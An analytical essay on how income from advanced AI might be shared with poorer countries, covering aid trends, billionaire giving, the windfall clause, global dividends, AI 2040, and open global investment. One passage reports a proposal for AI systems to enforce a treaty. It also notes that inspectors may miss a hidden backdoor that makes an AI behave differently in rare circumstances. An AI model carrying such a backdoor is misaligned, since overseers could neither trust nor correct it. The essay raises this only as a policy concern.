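Aid of $174.3 billion comes to about $26 a year for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. If the donors' economies became 100 times larger and the donors gave the same share of income, aid would come to about $2,560 a year for each person. That is almost the average income in India today and more than four times the average in Malawi.

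One essay on AI and capital makes a similar calculation with private fortunes. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times, to roughly 70,000 times its present level, before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take about five years if wealth doubled every four months, or 67 years if it grew by 18% a year. The $500,000 would be a single payment, not a yearly income.

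The researcher Carl Shulman is also relaxed about material poverty. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he points out that governments already redistribute a large part of what their countries produce. If output grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold and governments kept redistributing as they do now, people could on average be hundreds of times richer. Taxes might also do less harm than in Kopczuk and colleagues' model. Once machines do the work and natural resources limit output, a government can raise money by auctioning those resources without discouraging work.

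But Shulman's argument is mainly about citizens who have some political influence, or whose rulers are willing to share. A Malawian who gets nothing from US Social Security now would still get nothing if it became 100 times larger.

The share that donors give could also fall. Between 1960 and 2024, American output per person rose about 3.6-fold while donors' aid fell by a third as a share of their income. If the share kept falling by a third with every further 3.6-fold rise, it would be about 0.06% in an economy 100 times larger, and aid would come to roughly $600 per person instead of $2,560. Measuring the trend to 2025, after the big cuts, gives about $240. This is a crude extrapolation from one period, but both figures are far above $26, so donors could give a much smaller share of their income and still give much more aid.

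Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, which implies that the share should rise instead. A dollar becomes less valuable to Americans as they pull ahead of Malawians, so a government with even a small, constant concern for Malawians would give away a larger share of its income. Donors gave a smaller share after 1960, although their incomes pulled far ahead of those in many African countries. Either their concern shrank or governments don't make decisions this way.

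A bigger problem is that people could need help long before the donors' economies are large enough for a tiny share of them to provide generous aid. An economy growing at 18% a year, the rate in Coefficient Giving's central scenario, takes 28 years to become 100 times larger. At 3% it takes 156 years. If a garment worker in Lesotho loses her job to a robot three years into the 18% scenario, the same aid share provides $42 a year instead of $26. After ten years it provides $134.

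The money might also buy less than expected. In Kopczuk and colleagues' model, large transfers raise the cost of living in India from 33% to 78% of the American level, because people with more to spend compete for local services. Donors also don't divide aid equally, and some of it never leaves their own countries.

Finally, people can be comfortable and still have no influence. A family living on $2,560 a year from abroad could probably afford food and basic medicine, but it would have no say over how much it got the next year or what the donors wanted from its government in return. If machines did everything better, the family could no longer escape this dependence by working hard. Shulman worries in particular about people in dictatorships. A ruler who doesn't need them as soldiers or taxpayers has fewer reasons not to abuse them, and their main protections might be foreign pressure and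 the chance to emigrate.

### Do people give more as they get richer?

Billionaires are already thousands of times richer than most of their fellow citizens, so their giving is some evidence of how extreme wealth affects generosity. In an online debate about the essay that compared hopeful readers to a peasant in 1023, one commenter cited *Forbes*'s 2023 count, in which the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6% of their wealth, as a sign that people don't become much less selfish when they get vastly richer. Another took the same figures to suggest that the people who control advanced AI might give away something like 10% of their wealth, rather than 0.1%, and 10% would be plenty in an enormous economy.

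Their share has since fallen. According to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*, the 400 had given away $319 billion over their lifetimes by 2025. *Forbes* calculates the share like this:

Share given = lifetime gifts ÷ (lifetime gifts + current wealth)

With current wealth of $6.6 trillion, that comes to 4.6%, down from 5% the year before. The total they had given rose by 11% in a year, while their wealth rose by about 22%. Rising share prices can open this gap very quickly, and some people may give the money away later. *Forbes* also leaves out money still held in their foundations.

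Giving varies widely around the average. George Soros has given away more than three-quarters of his fortune, but only eleven of the 400 have given 20% or more. Elon Musk, the richest of them, has given 0.06%, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. If a few people end up owning most of the AI economy, how much they give away will depend greatly on who they are.

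Promises to give later are common. Since 2010, billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate at least half of their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. Fortune (2025) reports that only nine of the 256 signers had followed through. Most signers are still alive, though, and can keep the promise when they die. But a gift in a will requires very little sacrifice, because the giver can no longer use the money. If advanced medicine let billionaires live much longer, such gifts could also arrive decades later.

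Much of the money also stays in the donors' own countries. MacKenzie Scott gave away $19.2 billion in 2025, including $80 million to Howard University in Washington, according to Fortune (2026). Giving USA, an annual survey of donations, estimates that only about 6% of American charitable giving goes to international causes. If AI's owners gave away 5% of their wealth and followed the same pattern, 0.3% of that wealth would go abroad. The foundation that Bill and Melinda Gates set up has spent tens of billions of dollars on health in poorer countries, so even one couple can depart from this pattern on a very large scale.

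There is little sign that money makes people with ordinary incomes more selfish. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop tested this in *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor, or Do They Just Have More Money?* (2017). They put wrongly addressed envelopes, some visibly containing cash, through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city and counted how many households passed them on. Rich households did so more often. After allowing for the pressures of poverty and the poor's greater need for the money, they found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

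Americans' total charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of GDP for about fifty years, while output per person has more than doubled. This suggests that as people get richer, they give more money but roughly the same share of their income. The poorest countries would then get more in a richer world, as long as nothing else changed the givers' motives.

### Less leverage, cheaper gifts

Poorer countries have often got what they wanted because a richer country needed something from them, such as Brazil's market or Indonesia's virus samples.

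Transformative AI would weaken some of these positions. If robots sew shirts, a rich country has less reason to keep trading with Bangladesh. People who lose their wages buy less, so they matter less as customers. AI might also let laboratories design vaccines with fewer samples from other countries. Other positions could get stronger. A country with copper or lithium might ask for more, and a strategically located Pacific island would still interest rival navies.

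Countries with no minerals or useful location, including some of the poorest, would lose the most. But they never had much leverage over aid, and PEPFAR and debt relief helped some of them anyway. The loss of leverage would probably damage trade more than aid, because rich countries kept trade open mainly for their own gain. If those gains disappeared, poorer countries would depend more on aid.

Poorer countries would also have new rivals for the money. People in rich countries who had lost their jobs to AI would want support from the same governments, and they could vote. A government racing another country to build more powerful AI might prefer to spend the money on chips. Britain is already cutting aid to pay for defence.

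On the other hand, giving would cost the givers less. Suppose a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume. Then the loss from giving away a share of income is:

Loss = ln(income) − ln(income × (1 − share)) = −ln(1 − share)

Giving away 0.26% of income hurts a very rich person exactly as much as a moderately rich one, because income cancels out. This could explain why people give a fairly steady share as they get richer. But ending most extreme poverty takes a roughly fixed amount of cash, equal to about 0.3% of the world's output today and about 0.003% if output were 100 times larger and prices in poorer countries didn't change. A donor who finds today's share slightly too high might well accept giving one-hundredth of it.

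People's moral concern for strangers could also grow, as it has in the past. Before the Second World War, hardly any government gave regular aid to foreign countries it didn't rule, but by the 1970s almost every rich country did. The fall in aid since 1960 shows that further growth in this concern isn't guaranteed.

AI might also win over doubtful voters by showing them what their aid achieved. An AI with good values of its own might urge its owners to share more. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* casts doubt on relying on an AI's values, because AI companies and governments both have an interest in building AI that obeys them rather than its own moral judgement.

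According to the same essay, democracies would be fairly likely to tax the very rich heavily once an economy no longer needed them. "Faced with the idea of immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them", voters might drop their objections to a wealth tax. That is plausible within a country, but voters would still have to decide how much of the revenue to share with people abroad, and so far they have mostly chosen to share very little.

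### Who upholds the rules?

If poorer countries demanded treaties instead of pledges, they would still depend on judges to rule on the treaties, officials to obey the judges, and the government that controls the army to accept the result. In September 2025 the US administration let foreign aid money expire even though Congress had approved it by law. If rich countries can't be trusted to give, it isn't obvious that poorer countries can trust them to obey a law that requires them to give.

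One answer is that obeying a law takes less goodwill than giving a gift. An aid budget needs majority support every year, but a treaty payment usually continues until somebody acts to stop it, and that person may face courts, bondholders and angry neighbours. Britain paid its £2.3 billion customs bill to the EU after it had left, when probably very few British voters wanted to send the EU more money. Britain still had to trade and negotiate with the EU.

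This works because others can punish a government that breaks the rules. Advanced AI could give one country a large enough military and economic lead to ignore courts and trading partners, whatever it had promised when it was weaker. A company could do the same on a smaller scale. OpenAI capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised any further profit to a nonprofit. The company later announced that it wanted to change the arrangement, as Astral Codex Ten recounts.

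Shulman suggests having AI systems uphold a treaty. Several countries could jointly write the code and check the training data for the systems that run a leading country's economy and defences. The systems would then refuse orders to break the treaty, or would report anyone who tried to reprogram them. Because the systems would enforce the treaty instead of politicians, it might survive changes in political leadership.

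80,000 Hours' host, Rob Wiblin, asked what would stop the United States from swapping in a different AI once the country was far ahead. Shulman accepted that the problem might be hard to solve. Inspectors may fail to find a *backdoor*, a hidden instruction that makes an AI behave differently in rare circumstances, just as governments fail to find every flaw in Windows. Checking everything that goes into the AI might be easier than checking the finished system. Failing that, each country could train its own copy from a shared recipe, but every country would then have a potentially dangerous AI. All of these schemes also depend on the leading country letting inspectors in.

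The country leading in AI has the most reason to promise others a share of the gains when it is not yet far ahead. Shulman therefore thinks other countries should ask for binding assurances now. He gives the example of the Netherlands, which has bargaining power because only a Dutch company, ASML, can make the machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips. Malawi has no such bargaining power, so it would need countries with more leverage to be willing to bargain on its behalf.

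## Proposals to share AI income across borders

No company or government yet owes poorer countries a share of AI income, but people inside and outside the industry have proposed many ways to provide one. Some proposals depend on rich people keeping a promise, while others use contracts, national laws, company shares or a bargain over safety rules. Nobody knows how much money there would be, but we can say who could stop each kind of payment and how easily.

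### Gifts from AI fortunes

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion to widening access to AI, or about 15 cents for each person in low- and middle-income countries. The foundation plans to spend all its money and close by the end of 2045, so it couldn't provide a permanent income.

The owners of AI companies may have much more to give. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept a stake of about 26%, then worth some $130 billion. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion for health research and protection against AI's risks.

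Suppose Anthropic's founders owned shares worth $100 billion between them and put 80% into a fund that spent 4% a year. If all the spending went to poorer countries, it would come to $3.2 billion a year, just under 2% of what OECD donors gave in 2025. If the founders gave like other Americans, who send about 6% of their donations abroad, poorer countries would get less than $200 million a year. Several of the founders have ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages giving to the world's poorest people, so they might well send more.

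Very few of these promises can be enforced before the money is paid. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, but a public pledge that names no charity gives nobody a legal claim. Nor does The AI Pledge for Humanity, whose signers, at least 1,000 of them, promise to share their gains from AI and support a universal basic income.

The law is stricter once a founder has given shares to a foundation. The founder can't take them back, and the foundation must use them for charitable purposes, but these don't have to benefit poorer countries and could include a new building for an American university. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. If it abandons that mission, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court, but Malawi's health ministry can't.

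In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI write that for gifts to continue indefinitely, the owners of the robots would all have to value each other's cooperation and refuse to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho point out that a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end this arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

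Katya Klinova, who works on AI and development at the UN, argues that sharing AI's income and widening access to it won't be enough, partly because redistribution depends on powerful people remaining willing to share. AI that can discover drugs may never be used to look for treatments for diseases of the poor, because drug companies have long neglected those diseases. A foundation could pay for that search once, and any treatment it produced would remain useful even if the foundation lost interest or closed.

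### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed turning the promise into a contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI company would sign it before anyone knew which company, if any, would become enormously rich. It would then have to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold, which the contract sets as a share of the whole world's output. Their illustrative version has four brackets:

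| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share it must give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The rates work like income tax brackets. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company makes $3 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion, and $360 billion on the remaining $1.8 trillion. The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of its profit. That is more than twice the aid OECD donors gave in 2025, and more than the $318 billion a year that Levitt estimates it would cost to nearly end extreme poverty.

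But the clause raises a lot only if one company makes most of the profit. If ten companies each made $300 billion of the same $3 trillion in profit, they would owe $1.8 billion each, or $18 billion in total.

The company would sign the contract with a charity or trust, which could sue if the company didn't pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows this, because directors have wide freedom to give to charity when they think it helps the business. A company might sign to please the public, its regulators and its staff, and the expected cost would be low. If it put the chance of owing $371 billion in 20 years at one in a thousand, and discounted future money at 10% a year, it would value that obligation at about $55 million.

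The expected cost of signing a windfall clause rises as huge profits become more likely, so companies probably had their best chance to sign in 2020. None of the leading ones did. OpenAI's cap on its early investors' returns was the closest thing to a windfall clause, and the company removed it in its 2025 restructuring.

Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which plans for the economic effects of advanced AI, thinks the original clause is no longer enough. "Profits are pliable," Yelizarova writes in *The Missing Institution*. A company could reinvest its profits or move them to an affiliate that never signed, and its profits might stay just below a threshold for years. A better contract could cover the whole corporate group and its successors, and let the trust inspect the accounts. But the trust would still have to win in court against a company that might be the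 richest in history.

### A global dividend

Yelizarova's alternative is a global dividend, a regular payment to individuals from something like a sovereign wealth fund that belongs to everyone. The payments would begin in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew. The moral argument is that people everywhere helped make AI possible through the public data and accumulated knowledge that went into it, so the dividend is a right and not charity. Yelizarova also suggests that if AI companies want broad exemptions from copyright, society could ask for an income in return.

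A fund that paid out 4% a year would need about $8 trillion to provide the $318 billion a year in Levitt's estimate. That is about four times the size of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world.

Yelizarova considers several ways to raise the money besides an improved windfall clause:

- The fund could own shares in AI companies. It would have to get them early, before they became too expensive, and guess which companies would do well.
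- AI developers could make business customers pay into the fund if they replaced many of their workers. This works only if all the main developers insist on it, since a customer could otherwise switch to a cheaper one.
- Governments could tax AI profits and pass on part of the revenue. An article in Addis Fortune (2025) proposes a similar fund, which would charge the largest AI and cloud companies a modest levy on their profits or computing and pay the countries that automation hurts most.

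The last of these depends on the countries where the companies are based. Yelizarova hopes a crisis would change what governments are willing to do, as the Depression and the Second World War led 44 countries to create the IMF and the World Bank in 1944. But a crisis can also make governments less generous, as when Britain cut its aid in 2021 because of the cost of the pandemic.

Two American funds show how much the legal form matters. Alaska pays every resident a dividend from its oil fund, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year, but the state can reduce it. The governor cut it roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and children's shares stay in a trust until adulthood.

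Alaskans could respond by voting, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised bigger dividends. People in Burundi could not vote out the governments paying into a global fund. Their protection would have to come from money that contributors had already paid in and couldn't take back, and from trustees whom no single country could replace.

Giving people their own shares would not necessarily protect them either. When Russia privatised its state companies in the 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers for shares. Many people needed cash and did not know what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Yelizarova credits Czechoslovakia's better results with a similar scheme to public education and a more stable economy.

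### What AI 2040 would pay foreigners

One plan, *AI 2040*, does put a figure on what foreigners would get. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit group, published it in July 2026. In the plan's scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The project recommends this agreement and presents its effects as predictions.

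In the scenario, companies pay the US government for permits to use computing power and robots. The government gives most of the money to American adults as a "Citizen's Dividend" and sends some of it abroad. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, gives these amounts in 2025 dollars:

| Year | Each American adult | Average for people abroad | American payment as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | $45,000 | $1,200 | 38 |
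| 2035 | About $1 million | $9,000 | 111 |

According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, the foreign payments go to about 4 billion adults outside China, which has its own AI boom in the scenario. Benzinga puts the foreign payment in 2035 at $10,000. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, Americans get $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The project has revised the scenario several times, which may explain the differences.

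Paying 4 billion adults abroad $1,200 a year each would cost $4.8 trillion annually, about 165 times what the United States gave in aid in 2025. In Malawi, $1,200 is twice the average income.

Still, the foreign share of the money would shrink as America got richer, the same pattern aid has followed since 1960. The United States has about 270 million adults, so Americans would receive around $12 trillion in 2032, and people abroad would get 28% of the total. By 2035, Americans would receive around $270 trillion, and the foreign share would fall to 12%.

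Hamamoto reports that the project calls the low foreign payments "a concession to political reality" and doesn't consider them fair. Even these payments may be more than American politicians would accept. Congress would have to approve $4.8 trillion a year for foreigners, and it has recently struggled to finance a $3.2 billion pledge to the World Bank's fund for poor countries.

The best reply is that America's real GDP would grow by about 50% in 2032 in the scenario. At that rate, an economy the size of America's today would gain around $15 trillion in a year, and the foreign payments would equal about a third of that. But a later Congress could pass a law ending the payments, which would leave more money for Americans.

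The project's forecasters think the plan is unlikely to happen, with estimates ranging from 3% to 15%. They give an almost unrestrained race to superintelligence a 25% to 50% chance.

### Wealth funds for Americans

Most proposals from American companies and politicians exclude foreigners. In 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies put shares into a public fund that would pay all US citizens. OpenAI has since proposed a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, according to CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. Benzinga reports that OpenAI also offered the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company.

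Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) describes a plan from Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York. The government would tax the use of AI and take stakes in the leading companies, and payments would begin automatically if the economy met certain conditions. Semafor quotes Bores as calling them "direct payments to Americans". Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders, Altman and Elon Musk have all called for sharing AI wealth, but Saunders notes that they agree on nothing else in *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*.

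Politicians have a clear reason to limit these plans to their own country. Suppose the US government held 5% of a company worth $1 trillion and paid out 4% of the stake's value every year. Each American adult would get about $7.40. If every adult in the world got an equal share, each would get about 35 cents. Americans are just over 4% of the world's population, so a politician who proposed including everyone would be asking voters to give up about 95% of their payment.

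A fund could include foreigners without dividing the money equally. If it reserved 1% for poorer countries, an American who would have received $1,000 would get $990. But Congress could remove that 1% later.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they wanted from AI wealth. That is an average of 16 people per country, far too few to show what Kenyans or Indians think. Even a random sample of 1,041 people would have a margin of error of about three percentage points for the world as a whole, and surveys like this usually recruit online, which leaves out many of the poorest. Asking people outside America what they would like is useful, but their answers put no pressure on the governments and companies that would have to pay.

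### Owning part of the companies

A country that owned shares in AI companies could benefit from their profits without anybody having to vote for a payment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom favours a version called open global investment, in which one or more companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, under government regulation. People and governments all over the world can buy shares in these companies.

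Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches a company with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The others might be open only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and no single country could own more than, say, 20% of the company.

Bostrom compares open investment with an American government project that excluded the other 95.8% of the world's people. If all Americans had equal stakes in the project, the Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly more equal.

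The comparison is fair but has little bearing on poor countries. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2% of its wealth and hardly any shares, so most of the improvement would go to investors in countries like Germany and Japan. The foreign governments that already own parts of leading AI companies are also mostly rich. Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi in OpenAI.

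Bostrom concedes that people in lower-income countries would have very little influence, but asks what realistic alternative would give them more. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf.

Poor countries would struggle to pay for the shares. Suppose Malawi's government invested $100 million, a little under 1% of the country's annual income, and the shares became 100 times more valuable. Malawi would own $10 billion of shares, or about $450 per person. Spending 4% of that each year would give each Malawian $18 a year, far below the $1,200 in AI 2040, and in the meantime the government would have had $100 million less for clinics. The South would need about two-thirds of AI rents to keep the income gap from widening, and poor countries can't afford nearly that much at market prices.

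Poorer countries could also own parts of the AI supply chain at home, such as power plants, copper mines or data centres. A government can tax or regulate those more easily than shares in Californian companies, though it may need foreign partners to build them. Yelizarova warns that nobody knows where in the chain the profits will end up.

### Income and control

Trammell and Ho compare plans for sharing AI's gains by the control they give people as well as the income. Under a universal basic income, people receive money but control the machines only through the politicians they elect. Under a sovereign wealth fund, their government also votes as a shareholder and collects dividends wherever a company moves. If people own shares themselves, they can vote and collect dividends without going through the government. Under the plan that gives people the most direct control, each citizen would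 own some machines and have a device to shut them down, much as workers can now stop production by striking.

The case for control is that a state may stop supporting people when it no longer needs their work. Trammell and Ho say this view may be "too fatalistic", because rich countries pay large sums to retired and disabled people whose labour is not considered very valuable. These payments are good evidence of how states treat their own citizens, but weaker evidence of how they would treat foreigners, who, unlike pensioners, don't vote in their elections.

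An American dividend would therefore give a Malawian even less control than it would give an American. A fund that Malawi owned could keep collecting dividends after American politicians lost interest. But if Malawi's government controlled it, a corrupt president might spend the money or use it to stay in power. Shares with few votes also provide income without much control. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, for example, but a few people hold the controlling stakes.

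### Could the host country take the shares?

The government of the country where an AI company is based could seize it, force foreigners to sell or tax away their profits. Bostrom expects the temptation to be strong if the company becomes hugely profitable and vital to national security. The paper suggests several protections:

- The host government could promise in laws and treaties not to seize the company or single it out for punitive taxes.
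- The company could keep some data centres and copies of its AI abroad, where the host could not easily reach them.
- Influential people at home and abroad could own shares, so that they would lose money if the government took the company.
- Foreign countries could hold digital keys to the data centres. With nine countries, the machines might run as long as at least four sent a regular signal, so any six could stop them but no single country could.

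It is hard to imagine the United States giving foreign countries an off switch for technology its armed forces depended on. The other measures are more realistic, and American law already gives foreign owners some protection. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1931 that this requirement covers property owned by foreigners from friendly countries.

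But a government could freeze a poor country's shares without seizing the whole company. Influential American shareholders would oppose a seizure, but they would have little reason to object to a freeze that left their own shares alone. The United States did something similar after the Taliban took power in August 2021, when it froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. It had strong reasons to keep the money from the Taliban, but most Afghans had no say in who ruled them and badly needed a working banking system.

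Taxes could have a similar effect more slowly. The United States already takes 30% of the dividends its companies pay to foreign investors, unless a treaty lowers the rate. It exempts most dividends received by foreign governments, but Congress could end that exemption with an ordinary law. But mistreating shareholders, unlike cutting aid, may lead other foreign investors to sell their American shares and bonds.

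### Shares in exchange for safety

Poorer countries might also get a share of AI's income in return for helping to make AI safe. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate dangerous AI, try to stop its spread and share AI's benefits with countries that do the same. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, also list geopolitical aims among the reasons to share. The giver might want another country to inspect data centres, control chip sales or give up its own AI project.

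The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent. Most members promised never to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and it gave them a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small. But the International Atomic Energy Agency pays for most inspections from its members' compulsory dues, while its fund for technical help to poorer countries relies on voluntary contributions.

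AI 2040 includes a deal in which other countries follow the safety rules and in return get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no country besides the United States and China could do much with AI on its own. If so, those other countries would have little to bargain with, and their share of the wealth would be close to a gift.

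That probably underestimates them. In the scenario, inspectors fail to trace about 1% of the world's AI computing power, largely because of smuggling. Even a small country could make the agreement less reliable by refusing inspectors, because smugglers could hide chips there. The scenario also puts American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy or capture them if the deal collapsed. Mongolia could ask a high price for taking that risk.

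Some countries could withhold materials. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas. The price more than doubled. Most cobalt goes into batteries, not AI chips, but a poor country with a large share of any mineral that robots and data centres need could try the same. Buyers would look for substitutes and other suppliers, so withholding would work better for a few years than for decades.

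Malawi and Burundi have less to offer. They could bargain as part of a larger group, as African countries have over virus samples and the UN tax convention. But the leading countries might prefer to threaten them, since denying chips to a country that rejected inspections would cost less than paying it to accept them and might work just as well.

Some kinds of help would also be easier to withdraw than others. If a hospital uses an American AI system over the internet, the company can cut off access at any time. A hospital with its own computers and a copy of the model can keep using them, although they will gradually become outdated. Leading countries may refuse to give out copies of their best models, because anyone could then misuse them. They could more safely give money, power stations or company shares.

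### How hard the payments would be to stop

The table applies the earlier tests of durability to each design:

| Design | What would bind the giver | Who could stop it | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges by founders | Nothing until they give | The founder | Some embarrassment |
| Windfall clause | A contract | The company, by hiding profits or refusing to pay | A lawsuit |
| Global dividend | Rules of the fund | Contributors, but only for new money | Depends on how the fund raises money |
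| AI 2040's foreign payments | American law and perhaps a safety agreement | Congress | Less cooperation on safety |
| American wealth funds | American law, for Americans only | Congress | Angry voters |
| Shares owned by poorer countries | Property law | The host government | Compensation, nervous investors |
| Shares in exchange for safety | A treaty | Either side | The other side's cooperation |

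A windfall clause and a shareholding can both be legally binding, but a company can avoid paying under the clause by reporting lower profits. If it lowers them by reinvesting the money, a shareholder still owns part of whatever it builds. The clause also applies only above a profit threshold, which no company might reach if ten of them divided the market. Shares have no threshold, so they would still pay out.

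The main drawback of shares in AI companies is that poor countries can't afford many, which a gift could solve. Bostrom would like organisations that work for all of humanity, perhaps including a UN-controlled fund, to own a significant part of an AGI company. A founder, company or government could give shares to such a fund now, while they are still willing. The gift would take one generous decision instead of a new one every year, and it would cost least before the company became enormously valuable.

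Suppose a company worth $1 trillion gave 1% of its shares, worth $10 billion, to a fund for the 811 million people in extreme poverty. If the shares became 100 times more valuable and the fund spent 4% a year, each person would get about $49 a year. If the company gave 10% of its shares instead, each person would get about $490 a year, a little below the average income in Malawi today. The host government could still tax or freeze the fund, so its trustees would be wise to sell some shares early and keep the proceeds in several countries.
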